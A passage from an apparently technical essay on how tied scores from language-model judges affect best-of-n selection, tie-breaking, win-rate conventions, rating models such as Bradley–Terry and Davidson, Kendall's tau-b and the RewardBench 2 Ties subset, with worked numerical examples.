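Landesberg ran a smaller test that was closer to how developers normally use best-of-n selection, drawing four answers from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, for each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and the judge gave equal scores to 69.4% of pairs. Top-1 accuracy was 27.4%, and recovery was only 2.2%.

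The test is too small to show that selection within one model's answers is nearly useless. Each prompt accounts for about four percentage points of top-1 accuracy, so a few different picks could change the result substantially. The test does show how misleading a high overall correlation can be.

### Doubts about the reference labels

Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 score each answer once at a temperature of 1, so a second run could have produced different labels and sometimes a different "best" answer. The benchmark defines perfect selection as picking the answer with the highest label, even if that label was high by chance. No judge could predict this chance variation, so even an ideal judge would fall short of 100% recovery.

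Noise in the labels could have a large effect. If half the variance in labels within prompts were random, a judge that scored every answer at its true quality would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the labels and, under the normal model, a recovery of 71%. The amount of noise is unknown because nobody scored the answers repeatedly.

This is more serious because two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions and differed only through random sampling. Such answers can still differ in quality, and developers often choose among them. But when the real differences are small, random variation in the labels more often decides which answer counts as best.

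Noisy labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because recovery was also low on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Landesberg used 512 problems, each with 32 candidate solutions marked correct or incorrect. The within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The overall correlation was 0.38, much closer to the within-prompt figure than in the chat benchmark. Differences between problems accounted for 30% of the variance in correctness, so they could inflate the overall correlation less.

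### Was the judge really GPT-5?

Landesberg says the judge was the same version of GPT-5 that Landesberg and Narayan used for the reference labels. Both sets of scores used a scale from 0 to 100, but the judge's scores tied on 66.5% of pairs and the labels on 16.1%. Different prompts or settings might explain some of the difference. But in another of Landesberg's tests, on 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% when it scored four answers one at a time.

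The main results look more like those of GPT-4.1-nano, the much cheaper judge in the earlier study. When Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano against labels from GPT-5.2, its overall correlation was 0.49 and its within-prompt correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.47 and 0.27 in the main benchmark. But recovery doesn't match, since it was only 2% in the GPT-4.1-nano test.

The spread of the scores supports the same conclusion. In Sood's sample, 61% of GPT-4.1-nano's scores were exactly 0.85 on the rescaled range from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of the model's scores was 0.58 times that of the labels. Landesberg's published figures imply about the same ratio for the judge in the main benchmark.

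One possible explanation is that the benchmark used the stored GPT-4.1-nano scores, though Landesberg doesn't say so and the published figures aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out. If it did, the 21% recovery would have come from a small, cheap model and would be a poor guide to what stronger judges can do. The five-judge comparison, with recoveries from 18.6% to 69.4%, is a better indication of the range.

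### How common were top ties?

The claim that 99% of prompts had a top tie is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Landesberg attributes the ties to the judge using only about 20 distinct values, but four scores spread evenly and independently over 20 values would produce a top tie only about 10% of the time. In Landesberg's own simulation, rounding scores to 20 levels reduced recovery by less than three points. For 99% of prompts to have a top tie, scores would have to cluster heavily, and any answer that stood out would almost always have to score lower than the rest.

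The tie rate does mean that many prompts had ties for the top score. Four answers form six pairs, and a tie rate of 66.5% means that about four of the six tied on average. At most three pairs can tie unless all four answers do. At least 33% of the prompts must therefore have had a four-way tie, which left the choice to chance. The remaining prompts could all have had a clear winner without changing the tie rate.

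According to an appendix, the 99% figure comes from a sample of 500 prompts, on which the judge's accuracy was 48.4%. These figures are compatible only if almost every top tie involves just two answers and includes the best one, because a random choice between two tied answers finds a single best answer at most half the time. At most two of the six pairs could then tie, so the tie rate would be at most 33%, half the figure for the full benchmark.

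The sample may have been unusual, or Landesberg may have counted any answer that shared the highest label as correct. Another of Landesberg's tables divides prompts with a clear top score into nine groups and reports an average for each. If only 1% of the 5,000 prompts had a clear top score, those nine averages would be based on about 50 prompts in total. The published figures show only that somewhere between a third and nearly all of the prompts had a tie for the top score.

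## Does it matter how a tie is broken?

The rule for breaking ties matters only when answers of different quality share the top score. In one 2026 audit, most problems had a tie for the top score, but even choosing the worst tied answer every time barely changed the results, because the tied answers were nearly always all right or all wrong. Answers tied by a language-model judge often differ more in quality, so a developer should measure the effect of the tie-breaking rule before dismissing it.

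### The rules in use

The simplest rule is to keep the first of the tied answers. Developers can adopt it without meaning to, because common functions for finding a maximum, such as NumPy's argmax, return the first position where it occurs. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states that it uses this rule. Its judges gave each of up to 40 answers a whole-number score from 0 to 100, and if several shared the highest score, the one the model generated first won.

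Random tie-breaking, which Landesberg uses, makes the result vary a little from run to run, but the order of the answers doesn't affect it.

Other tie-breaking rules use additional evidence. TMUHLLA, a team in the contest that Chen and colleagues describe, ranked research reports by the scores of a Gemma-4 31B judge. Only to break exact ties, it combined rubric-based scores from a second model, Qwen3-32B, with text features and pairwise comparisons. The team kept a comparison only if the same report won in both presentation orders. TMUHLLA came third of eight teams on overall accuracy in the final round, but that result doesn't show how much the tie-breaking helped because it reflects the whole system.

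A program can easily break a tie by keeping the longer answer, but this can bring back a preference that the developer wanted to avoid. Zhang and colleagues tell their judge not to reward an answer merely for being longer, and a length rule would do that whenever two answers tied.

A second judge used to break ties can bring its own biases. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examines models that choose among candidate answers to questions about long videos. On EgoSchema, a set of five-option questions, the weak model Phi-3.5-Vision chose option A more often than A was correct, by 4.4 percentage points in one set-up and 8.0 in another. If a model like this breaks ties, the outcome will depend partly on the order of the answers.

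A developer can also show the judge all the tied answers together and require a ranking without ties. The closest 2026 example is *You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which selects language models to work as a team. An interviewer model questions each candidate and scores it separately. Because these scores tend to bunch together, the interviewer then sees several anonymised interviews at once and scores them again. This second round isn't limited to tied candidates, and it produces scores rather than a ranking, so new ties are possible.

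Scoring the tied answers again or comparing them in pairs uses extra judge calls to look for a difference that the first scores didn't show.

### How to bound the effect

A developer with reference labels can work out how much the tie-breaking rule could matter without testing every rule. For each prompt, the developer finds the lowest, average and highest label among the answers that share the top score. Averaging each of these over all prompts gives the result if every tie went to the worst answer, the expected result if ties were broken at random, and the result if every tie went to the best answer. A prompt with a single top answer adds the same value to all three averages.

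Suppose a judge scores four answers to each of three prompts. The judge's scores are in brackets after the true qualities.

| Prompt | Quality (judge's score) | Worst tied | Average tied | Best tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 (9), 0.70 (9), 0.60 (7), 0.60 (6) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.80 (8), 0.80 (8), 0.80 (8), 0.40 (5) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.70 (6), 0.60 (8), 0.50 (5), 0.20 (4) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
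| All three | | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Picking at random among all four answers would give an average quality of 0.63, and perfect selection would give 0.80. Recovery is therefore 40% if every tie goes to the worst answer, 60% with random tie-breaking and 80% if every tie goes to the best.

Two of the three prompts have a tie for the top score, but only the tie on prompt A affects the range, because the tied answers to prompt B are equally good. On prompt C, the judge gives the wrong answer the highest score, so no tie-breaking rule can recover the last 20 points.

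A better rule could improve on random tie-breaking by at most 20 points here, the gap between the average and the best result. The best result is picked using the labels, which a developer choosing an answer in practice doesn't have.

If answers are labeled only right or wrong, the gap between the best and worst results of tie-breaking equals the share of prompts whose tied group contains both right and wrong answers.

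### An audit of a score with seven values

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) applied these bounds to questions about cause and effect. A typical question gives a diagram of which variables influence which, and asks for any set of variables that satisfies a formal condition. Several sets can be right.

The scorer was a rule-based program, not a language model. It ran six checks on each answer and gave one point for each check passed, so scores ranged from 0 to 6. The program then selected the earliest answer with the highest score. The audit covered eight versions of Qwen and Mistral models. Each version answered the same 126 problems in three runs, producing eight answers per problem in each run.

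| Answering model | Top ties | Right, worst tied | Right, first tied | Right, best tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 91.0% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 69.6% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79.6% | 47.1% | 47.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on the answer format | 76.7% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 7B, compressed to 4 bits | 75.3% | 34.1% | 38.4% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 7B, trained with the checker's rewards | 72.7% | 45.7% | 46.0% | 46.3% |
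| Qwen 32B | 67.5% | 62.2% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen 32B, compressed to 4 bits | 63.8% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 50.6% | 36.1% | 36.7% | 38.1% |

For seven of the eight models, breaking every tie in favor of the worst answer instead of the first lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. The exception, the compressed Qwen 7B, lost 4.3 points. (The paper's main text names the compressed Qwen 32B as the exception, but it lost only 0.3 points in the detailed results.) Even with ties broken this way, the compressed Qwen 7B was right 34.1% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a majority vote among its answers. The tie-breaking rule therefore can't explain the checker's advantage over voting.

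The number of ties is a poor guide to these differences. Qwen 14B had the most top ties, but its best and worst results differ by only 1.1 points, because right and wrong answers shared the top score in about 1% of cases. The compressed Qwen 7B had fewer ties, but right and wrong answers did so in 6.0% of its cases.

Ties between valid and invalid answers were rare largely because the checker was accurate. On this benchmark, the checker and the final grading applied the same test of validity to the same diagram. Most ties were therefore between answers that were all valid or all invalid, so the choice among them did not affect the result.

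The same study also tested a language-model judge, Mistral NeMo 12B, on a separate set of 498 problems. The judge gave its maximum score to 78% of the candidate answers, so under the first-answer rule it must have picked the first answer on roughly four problems in five. Its picks were right on 6.0% of the problems, compared with 7.2% for always taking the first answer. At least one candidate was right on 23.1% of the problems, and many of those right answers were probably tied with wrong ones. The bounds for this judge would therefore be much further apart than those for the checker.

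### An audit of tied votes

*Selecting or Solving?* includes a similar check for tied votes rather than tied judge scores. Qwen3.5-27B answered each multiple-choice question about a video eight times, and the most common option won. If two options tied, the one that had appeared first won. Ties occurred on 3.98% of the questions in MLVU-Test and 6.26% of those in Video-Holmes.

The audit tested whether the tie-breaking rule could explain why Phi-3.5-Vision did worse than the vote when choosing among the same answers. Phi did significantly worse under all three rules that don't use the correct answer: picking the option that appeared first, the alphabetically first option or the alphabetically last one. The choice of rule changed the size of the deficit by up to 1.23 points on MLVU-Test, so the paper draws no conclusions from differences smaller than about 1.2 points. When the audit also resolved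 ties using the correct answers, to find the extremes, the range reached 4.30 points on Video-Holmes.

This 4.30 matches the 4.3 in the causal-reasoning study only by coincidence. The 4.30 is the distance between two extremes, while the 4.3 compares the worst choice with the first answer.

Ties were far rarer in the vote than in the causal-reasoning study, but each one mattered more. Tied options on a multiple-choice question are different answers, so at most one can be right. How the tie is broken matters whenever the right option is among them, as it was in well over half of the tied questions.

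### When the rule matters

The tie-breaking rule can have a large effect when answers tie for the top score on many prompts and the tied answers differ in quality. Landesberg's main benchmark appears to meet both conditions. All four answers tied on at least a third of its prompts. On those prompts, picking at random achieves none of the possible gain, while picking the best answer would achieve all of it. If they offered as much room for improvement as the other prompts, always picking the best answer on them would add about 33 points to the judge's 21% recovery. The true figure may be lower, because a judge is more likely to tie answers that are similar in quality.

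That potential gain is available only to a rule that can tell which answer is better. Taking the first answer can't do so if the order is arbitrary. Vaidya and colleagues prove a formula for this case, where the answers are independent draws from one model:

chance that the pick is right = average of w(M) over prompts

Here M is the highest score among a prompt's answers, and w(M) is the share of all answers scoring M that are right. If 70% of answers scoring 6 are right, a pick with a score of 6 has a 70% chance of being right, wherever it stands in the list. Random tie-breaking has the same expected accuracy. The first-answer rule should be harmless in the tests by Zhang and colleagues because they drew all the answers to a question from a single model with fixed settings.

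When answers come from different models, their order can depend on which model wrote them. Suppose a file always lists model A's answer before model B's, and the judge ties the two on 600 of 1,000 prompts. On those prompts, A's answers have an average quality of 0.80 and B's 0.70. Taking the first answer gives 0.80 on the tied prompts, and a coin flip gives 0.75. If the file listed B first, taking the first answer would give 0.70. Reversing the file would change the average quality over all 1,000 prompts by 0.06 with no change in the judge's scores.

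If ties go to the first answer listed and model A's answers always come first in the file, the judge would appear to prefer A even when it scored the answers equally. If A is also the better model, a judge that gives every answer the same score would appear to pick the better model every time. Order can carry information with a single model too, for example if each answer is a revision of the one before. Shuffling the answers before selection, or breaking ties at random, removes the problem.

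### Why answer length helped on one measure and hurt on another

Landesberg tested the effect of answer length with a calibration model, which converts a judge's score into a prediction of the reference label. A version that used only the score, and could not reverse the order of two answers, lowered recovery by about 0.3 percentage points on average across five judges. When Landesberg added answer length to the model, two answers with the same score could receive different predictions. Recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but directional agreement, the share of untied pairs that the judge orders correctly, fell by 3.7 points.

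Breaking ties by length can improve selection while lowering directional agreement, because directional agreement leaves out ties. Suppose a judge decides 40 of 100 pairs of answers and gets 30 right, so its directional agreement is 75%. A coin flip on the other 60 pairs would get about 30 right, for a total of about 60. If length decides those 60 pairs instead and gets 33 right, the total rises to 63, so selection improves slightly. But directional agreement now covers all 100 pairs and falls to 63%, because the newly decided pairs are harder and length is a weak guide to them.

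Landesberg attributes the result to the calibration model breaking ties in ways that don't track quality. That accounts for the fall in agreement but not the rise in recovery, since random tie-breaking was already the baseline. If the gain is real, breaking ties by length must have picked the better answer slightly more often than chance, or picked it where the difference in quality was large. The calibration model may also have changed the order of some answers that weren't tied. Some of the 2.6-point gain could also be chance, since there were only 500 prompts and all five judges shared them.

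Tie-adjusted agreement is a fairer measure of such a change, because it covers the same pairs before and after. In the example, it rises from 60% to 63%.

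## How should ties be counted when models or judges are compared?

The rule for counting ties can decide which of two models comes out ahead. If an evaluator wants a single number, counting each tie as half a win is the best default. Publishing wins, ties and losses separately is better still, because readers can then apply any rule they like. Ties also matter when testing judges, because some answers are equally good and a judge that always picks a winner gets those pairs wrong.

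### One set of results, four win rates

Suppose an evaluator compares models X and Y with the same baseline on 100 prompts. X wins 30, ties 60 and loses 10. Y wins 55, ties 5 and loses 40.

| Rule | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 75% | 58% | X |
| Half credit | 60% | 57.5% | X |
| Wins only | 30% | 55% | Y |
| Wins or ties | 90% | 60% | X |

If a tie earns a fixed credit s, X scores 30 + 60s and Y scores 55 + 5s. These scores are equal when s is about 0.45, so X leads under half credit only because 0.5 is slightly above that value.

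The rules measure different things. "Wins only" shows how often users would get a better answer than before, while "wins or ties" shows how often they would get one at least as good. Half credit measures the balance of wins over losses, since it equals 50% plus half the difference between the win and loss rates. Dropping ties shows how often the model wins when the judge picks a winner, but not how rarely the judge picks one. A model with 3 wins, 96 ties and 1 loss would also get 75%.

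A simple test of the strength of the evidence for a lead divides the surplus of wins over losses by the square root of the number of decided comparisons. The result is 20/√40, or 3.2, for X and 15/√95, or 1.5, for Y. Values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance, so X is very probably better than the baseline, while Y's lead could be luck. The test is the same whether ties get half credit or are dropped, because counting a tie as exactly one half pulls the average towards 50% but also reduces the scatter around it. The choice between these two rules therefore changes the size of the reported lead but not the strength of the evidence for it.

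### Tie rules in published results

AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench are benchmarks in which an automated judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. All three score a tie halfway between a win and a loss.

- **AlpacaEval** gives each side half a win if the two answers are identical. Version 2 otherwise uses the judge's probability of preferring each answer, so a judge that is almost undecided contributes about 0.5.
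- **Arena-Hard** has five possible verdicts and runs each comparison in both orders. A tie counts as half a win, and a "much better" verdict counts three times as much as a slight preference.
- **WildBench** awards 1 point for a much better answer, 0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, and the same amounts below zero for losses. It also has an option that creates ties on purpose: a slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters.

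Company announcements don't always follow this convention. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it announced that the model "beats or ties" industry professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, a test in which human experts compare a model's work with a professional's. This is the "wins or ties" rule, which gives model X a score of 90%. From OpenAI's figure alone, the half-credit win rate could be anywhere from 35%, if every success was a tie, to 71%, if none was. Readers who assume that 50% means equality will misread the figure, because two equally good contestants who tie 40% of the time would each "win or tie" 70% of comparisons.

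Half credit has a particularly clear justification when answers are simply right or wrong. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, turned the results of 20 models on competition mathematics into pairwise results. A model wins if it solves a problem that the other fails, and the two tie if both succeed or both fail. The win rate with half credit is:

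win rate = (wins + ties/2) / (wins + ties + losses)

In this setting, wins minus losses equals the difference in the number of problems solved. If A solves 70 of 100 problems and B solves 60, A's win rate with half credit is 55% however much their successes overlap. With ties dropped, A's win rate could be anywhere from 57% (40 wins and 30 losses) to 100% (10 wins and no losses). Half credit therefore preserves the order of accuracy, while dropping ties makes the result depend on how many problems both models solve.

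### What studies of human votes add

Two studies tested rules for counting ties on human votes from Chatbot Arena and related sites. Their results may not carry over to automated judges, which often give ties for different reasons than people do.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* asks how many votes an evaluator needs to detect a real difference between two models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, and one pair in ten had a tie rate above about 23%. The study describes each pair by its margin, the distance between one model's share of the votes and 50%. With a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the number of votes needed is approximately:

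n = 2.63 / margin²

The study then recalculated the margins under three rules. The table shows the 10th percentile, so only a tenth of the pairs had smaller margins.

| Treatment of ties | Margin | Published number of votes | Number from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.133 | 186 | 149 |
| Half credit | 0.105 | 300 | 239 |
| Count them against one model | 0.093 | 385 | 304 |

The published numbers are about a quarter higher than the paper's formula gives. The paper's main results also drop ties, but their 10th-percentile margin is 0.082, which would require about 395 votes. The increase from one rule to the next is therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

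Even that increase is partly an artefact. The formula assumes that every vote is a win or a loss, so it reflects the smaller margin under half credit but not the smaller scatter. If the first two rows describe the same pair of models, the fall from 0.133 to 0.105 implies that about 21% of the votes were ties. An evaluator would then need about 236 votes to get 186 decided ones, which is well below 300. Ties do increase the number of votes needed, because they don't favor either side, but giving them half credit doesn't increase it further. The third rule is best treated as a stress test, since it is designed to bias the result against one model.

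*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* questions whether a tie shows that two models are equally good. Rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess, assume that it does. After each comparison, Elo changes a model's rating by:

change = K × (result − expected result)

K is a constant, and the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A model with a 100-point lead has an expected result of 0.64, so a draw lowers its rating by 0.14K points and raises its opponent's by the same amount.

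The researchers replayed about 160,000 votes in chronological order from three datasets, each with 30–40% draws. Before each vote, they used the current ratings to predict a win, a loss or a draw, and then updated the ratings. In a second version, they left the ratings unchanged after a draw but still counted draws when measuring accuracy. This gave average relative gains in accuracy of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. For example, Elo's accuracy on one dataset rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no improvement, so the gain didn't come merely from making fewer updates.

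The result suggests that many draws reflect the question more than the models, but the effect is small. The two studies also found different patterns in when people declare ties. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, the difference between two models' ratings had almost no relation to the chance of a draw, except that draws were slightly rarer among the most unequal pairs. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, tie rates fell clearly as margins grew, with a correlation of −0.575. The first study looked at single votes and the second at whole pairs of models, which may explain some of the difference.

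### Models that give ties their own probability

A leaderboard has to combine results from many pairs of models, some of which never met. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

P(A wins) = a / (a + b)

An evaluator finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. The model does not allow for ties, so the evaluator must drop them, count them as half a win for each side, or extend the model. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe two classic extensions and use them for training.

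The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge notices a difference only if it is large enough. A parameter ν, which is at least 1, sets this threshold:

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab / ((a + νb)(b + νa))

The Davidson model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement. The ratio of A's wins to B's wins must equal the ratio of their strengths, whatever the number of ties. The chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. With a parameter κ, which is at least 0:

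P(A wins) = a / (a + b + κ√(ab))

P(tie) = κ√(ab) / (a + b + κ√(ab))

In both models, B's chance of winning follows by swapping a and b. Setting ν to 1 or κ to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. (Chen, Yang and colleagues write 2ν where κ stands here.)

Suppose A has strength 4 and B has strength 1. With ν = 3 and κ = 2, two equally strong contestants would tie half the time in either model.

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's win rate, ties dropped | A's win rate, half credit |
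|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 80.0% | 0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Rao–Kupper | 57.1% | 35.2% | 7.7% | 88.1% | 74.7% |
| Davidson | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 80.0% | 66.7% |

Under the Davidson model, dropping the ties gives exactly the Bradley–Terry figure of 80%. Under Rao–Kupper, dropping them exaggerates A's advantage, because the threshold removes a larger share of the weaker contestant's wins than of A's.

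Half credit has no separate parameter for ties and counts each one in the Bradley–Terry model as half a win for each side, which is the expected result between two equal contestants. Every tie therefore pulls the two estimated strengths together. In the Davidson row, half credit gives A a win rate of 66.7%. A still ranks first, but the Bradley–Terry strength ratio would be 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

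The choice of extension can also change the ranking. Suppose an evaluator fits each extension to the results of X and Y against the baseline, with one shared tie parameter and the baseline's strength set to 1. The Davidson model gives X a strength of about 1.84 and Y 1.57. Rao–Kupper gives X about 1.46 and Y 1.54, so Y moves ahead. When all models face the same baseline equally often, Davidson ranks them by wins plus half their ties, as half credit does. Rao–Kupper ranks them by (wins + ties) / (losses + ties), which is higher for Y (60/45) than for X (90/70).

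Neither model fits these results well. With a single tie parameter, both predict about 32 or 33 ties for each of X and Y, but the real numbers are 60 and 5. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found the same problem in about 1.37 million human votes, 20.4% of them ties, on 129 chatbots. The original Rao–Kupper and Davidson models had errors of more than 10% on ties. The researchers then let the tie parameter vary between pairs, with a contribution from each chatbot, and this reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. The order of the leading chatbots was stable across the models they compared, but lower ranks changed more.

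There is less evidence for automated judges. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) ranked 20 models using verdicts from GPT-5 and a smaller judge, M-Prometheus-14B. Its main method was Bradley–Terry with half credit for ties, and it used the Davidson model only as a check.

Their method also discards sets of verdicts that contain many contradictions, and it counts some patterns of ties as contradictions, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Under Rao–Kupper's reasoning, a sound judge might produce this pattern. If the judge detects only differences of more than 1 point, and the true qualities of A, B and C are 1.6, 0.8 and 0, it will tie A with B and B with C but still prefer A to C. The filter brought the rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's on average, but it may also discard some accurate verdicts.

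### The tie rule can reorder judges too

The same choice arises when an evaluator tests judges against reference labels. The table applies three rules to the four judges from Girrbach and colleagues' five-point test. The half-credit figures are calculated from the published shares of correct and tied pairs.

| Judge | Strict credit | Half credit | Lenient credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1% | 71.4% | 92.6% |
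| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 71.9% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B | 32.5% | 53.9% | 75.3% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 51.4% | 85.9% |

Each rule produces a different order. The top two are so close that their reversal means little, but the change at the bottom is large. InternLM2.5 ties many more pairs than Llama 8B, so it is 16 points behind under strict credit and 11 points ahead under lenient credit.

Strict credit rewards guessing. Breaking InternLM2.5's ties at random would raise its strict accuracy from 16.9% to about 51.4% without improving its ability to identify the better answer. Lenient credit rewards declaring a tie whenever the judge is uncertain. Half credit rewards neither, so it is the right rule when every pair has a better answer and the user must choose one.

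Strict credit is still common. *RewardBench* (2024) counts a pair as correct only when the preferred answer has the higher score. This does little harm to reward models whose scores have many decimal places, since they hardly ever tie, but it can lower the measured accuracy of a judge that gives whole-number scores much more. The benchmark's baseline for guessing is 50%, but a judge that tied every pair would get 0%.

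*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests judges on groups of four answers from RewardBench 2. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, sometimes several times, and a group counts as correct only if the right answer alone has the highest average. Averages tie less often than single scores, so some of any improvement from repeated scoring could come from breaking ties. If the right answer shared the top score with one other answer in 20% of groups, adding a tiny random number to each score would raise accuracy by 10 percentage points. Doing so would not raise accuracy under the partial credit that Malik and colleagues use.

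Even with partial credit for ties, a leaderboard can hide their effect. Malik and colleagues found that general-purpose models often gave several of the four answers the same rating. They also asked each model to pick the best of the four, and published whichever result was better. A high rank on their leaderboard therefore doesn't show that a model's scores are fine enough to select answers.

### Kendall's tau-b

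Reference labels can contain ties as well, and simple accuracy then needs a rule for those. Kendall's tau-b is a common alternative. It compares two rankings by counting the pairs they order the same way (C), the pairs they order in opposite ways (D), the pairs that only the judge ties (J), and the pairs that only the reference ties (R):

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + J)(C + D + R))

Tau-b runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Hariri and colleagues use it to compare whole rankings of models, where ties are rare. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the rankings from 71 other methods had an average tau-b of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by accuracy.

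Tau-b is less suitable for judges with many ties. Suppose the reference labels rank one item above the other in each of 100 pairs. Judge 1 gets 40 pairs right and 10 wrong, and ties the other 50. Judge 2 gets 68 right and 32 wrong, with no ties.

- Judge 1: (40 − 10) / √(100 × 50) = 0.42
- Judge 2: (68 − 32) / √(100 × 100) = 0.36

Judge 1 has the higher tau-b, but Judge 2 would choose the better answer more often, 68% of the time to Judge 1's 65% if coin flips break Judge 1's ties. Judge 1's tau-b is higher because J appears in only one of the two factors under the square root, so a tie adds less to the denominator than a decided pair does. Tau-b also leaves out every pair that both the judge and the reference tie, so a judge gets no credit for correctly scoring two answers as equal.

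### Tie calibration in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation met this problem before language-model judges became common. Their human raters often gave two translations the same score, while automatic measures, which scored to many decimal places, almost never did. *Ties Matter* (2023) showed that the existing versions of Kendall's tau handled such cases badly and could sometimes be gamed. The paper proposed a simpler standard, the share of pairs that a measure correctly ranks as better, worse or equal.

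A measure that never ties would always fail on the equal pairs, so the paper added a step called tie calibration. The evaluator chooses a threshold and treats any smaller difference in score as a tie. The best threshold is the one that gives the highest accuracy. Take five pairs of translations:

| Difference in the measure's scores | Human verdict | Does the measure favor the right translation? |
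|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Equal | – |
| 0.03 | Equal | – |
| 0.04 | One is better | Yes |
| 0.20 | One is better | Yes |
| 0.30 | One is better | No |

With no tie threshold, the measure gets two of the five pairs right. If differences of up to 0.03 count as ties, it gets four right. If the threshold rises to 0.25, the measure wrongly counts the third and fourth pairs as ties and again gets two right.

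The annual WMT contest for translation measures adopted this method in 2023. However, choosing the threshold on the test data gives each measure a small unfair advantage, which a held-out set of pairs would avoid. Also, if people tie 60% of pairs, a measure that ties every pair is 60% accurate. Dilanni and Deutsch's later method needs no threshold. It correlates differences in score, so a pair with nearly equal scores has little influence on the result, whichever way the measure orders it.

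Tie calibration can turn meaningless small differences in an automated judge's scores into ties, but it can't separate two answers that both got an 8.

### When picking a winner is the mistake

Coarse scores can give the same score to answers of different quality, and the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests for the opposite failure, which is scoring equally good answers too far apart. Each of the subset's 102 prompts, such as the rainbow question, has several right answers. Malik and colleagues combine the two requirements in the last columns of the table into one weighted score.

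| Judge's scores | Red (right) | Green (right) | Brown (wrong) | All right answers above wrong ones? | Gap between right and wrong larger than spread among right answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 9 | 9 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | 9 | 6 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | No | No |

Judge 2 never ties, and it would look perfect in a test that only compared right answers with wrong ones. But it rates red 3 points above green, though both are right, and green only 1 point above a wrong answer. Training a chatbot on these scores would push it more strongly to say "red" instead of "green" than to say "green" instead of "brown". Judge 1, which ties the right answers, does best.

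A model that is good at finding the better answer doesn't necessarily do well on Ties. In the 2025 results, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scored 96.6% on Focus, a subset that tests whether a model can tell relevant answers from off-topic ones, but only 67.4% on Ties. Claude Opus 4 scored lower on Focus, at 86.2%, and higher on Ties, at 83.7%. Ties has only 102 prompts, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but the gap between these two models is about 16 points.

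The meaning of a "Ties" score varies between studies. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, report that a rubric raised the judge Qwen3-32B's score on the Ties subset from 56.86% to 82.35%. These figures correspond exactly to 58 and 84 of the 102 prompts, so they appear to be plain accuracy rather than the benchmark's weighted score. The researchers conclude that rubrics help judges resolve ambiguous cases. Plain accuracy can show that the judge prefers right answers to wrong ones more often with a rubric, but not whether it treats the right answers as equally good.

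The overall score also depends on how much weight the Ties subset gets. Malik and colleagues weight the six subsets equally, so the Ties prompts determine a sixth of the total score although they make up only 5% of the benchmark. The overall figures that Xie and colleagues give for Qwen3-32B match an average in which every prompt counts equally. They also report that Qwen3-8B with a rubric scored 80.9%, ahead of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 78.2%. The reward model's score is close to the 78.4% that Malik and colleagues obtained by weighting the subsets equally. If every prompt counts equally, Malik and colleagues' results for the same model come to about 84%. The rubric's lead may therefore come from comparing scores that were averaged differently.

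Other researchers leave the subset out, either because it uses a different scoring procedure (*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*) or because it doesn't suit their set-up (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Both papers therefore test judges only on prompts with a single right answer, where a judge can lose points for a tie but never for giving different scores to equally good answers.

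## What do tied scores do to the training of models?

When a developer trains a model on preference pairs, one answer in each pair must be labeled as better, so tied scores lead to an arbitrary label that the model then learns from. In reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, the model learns nothing when all the scores are equal, but a difference of one step on the scale can count as much as a large difference in quality.

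### From scores to preference pairs

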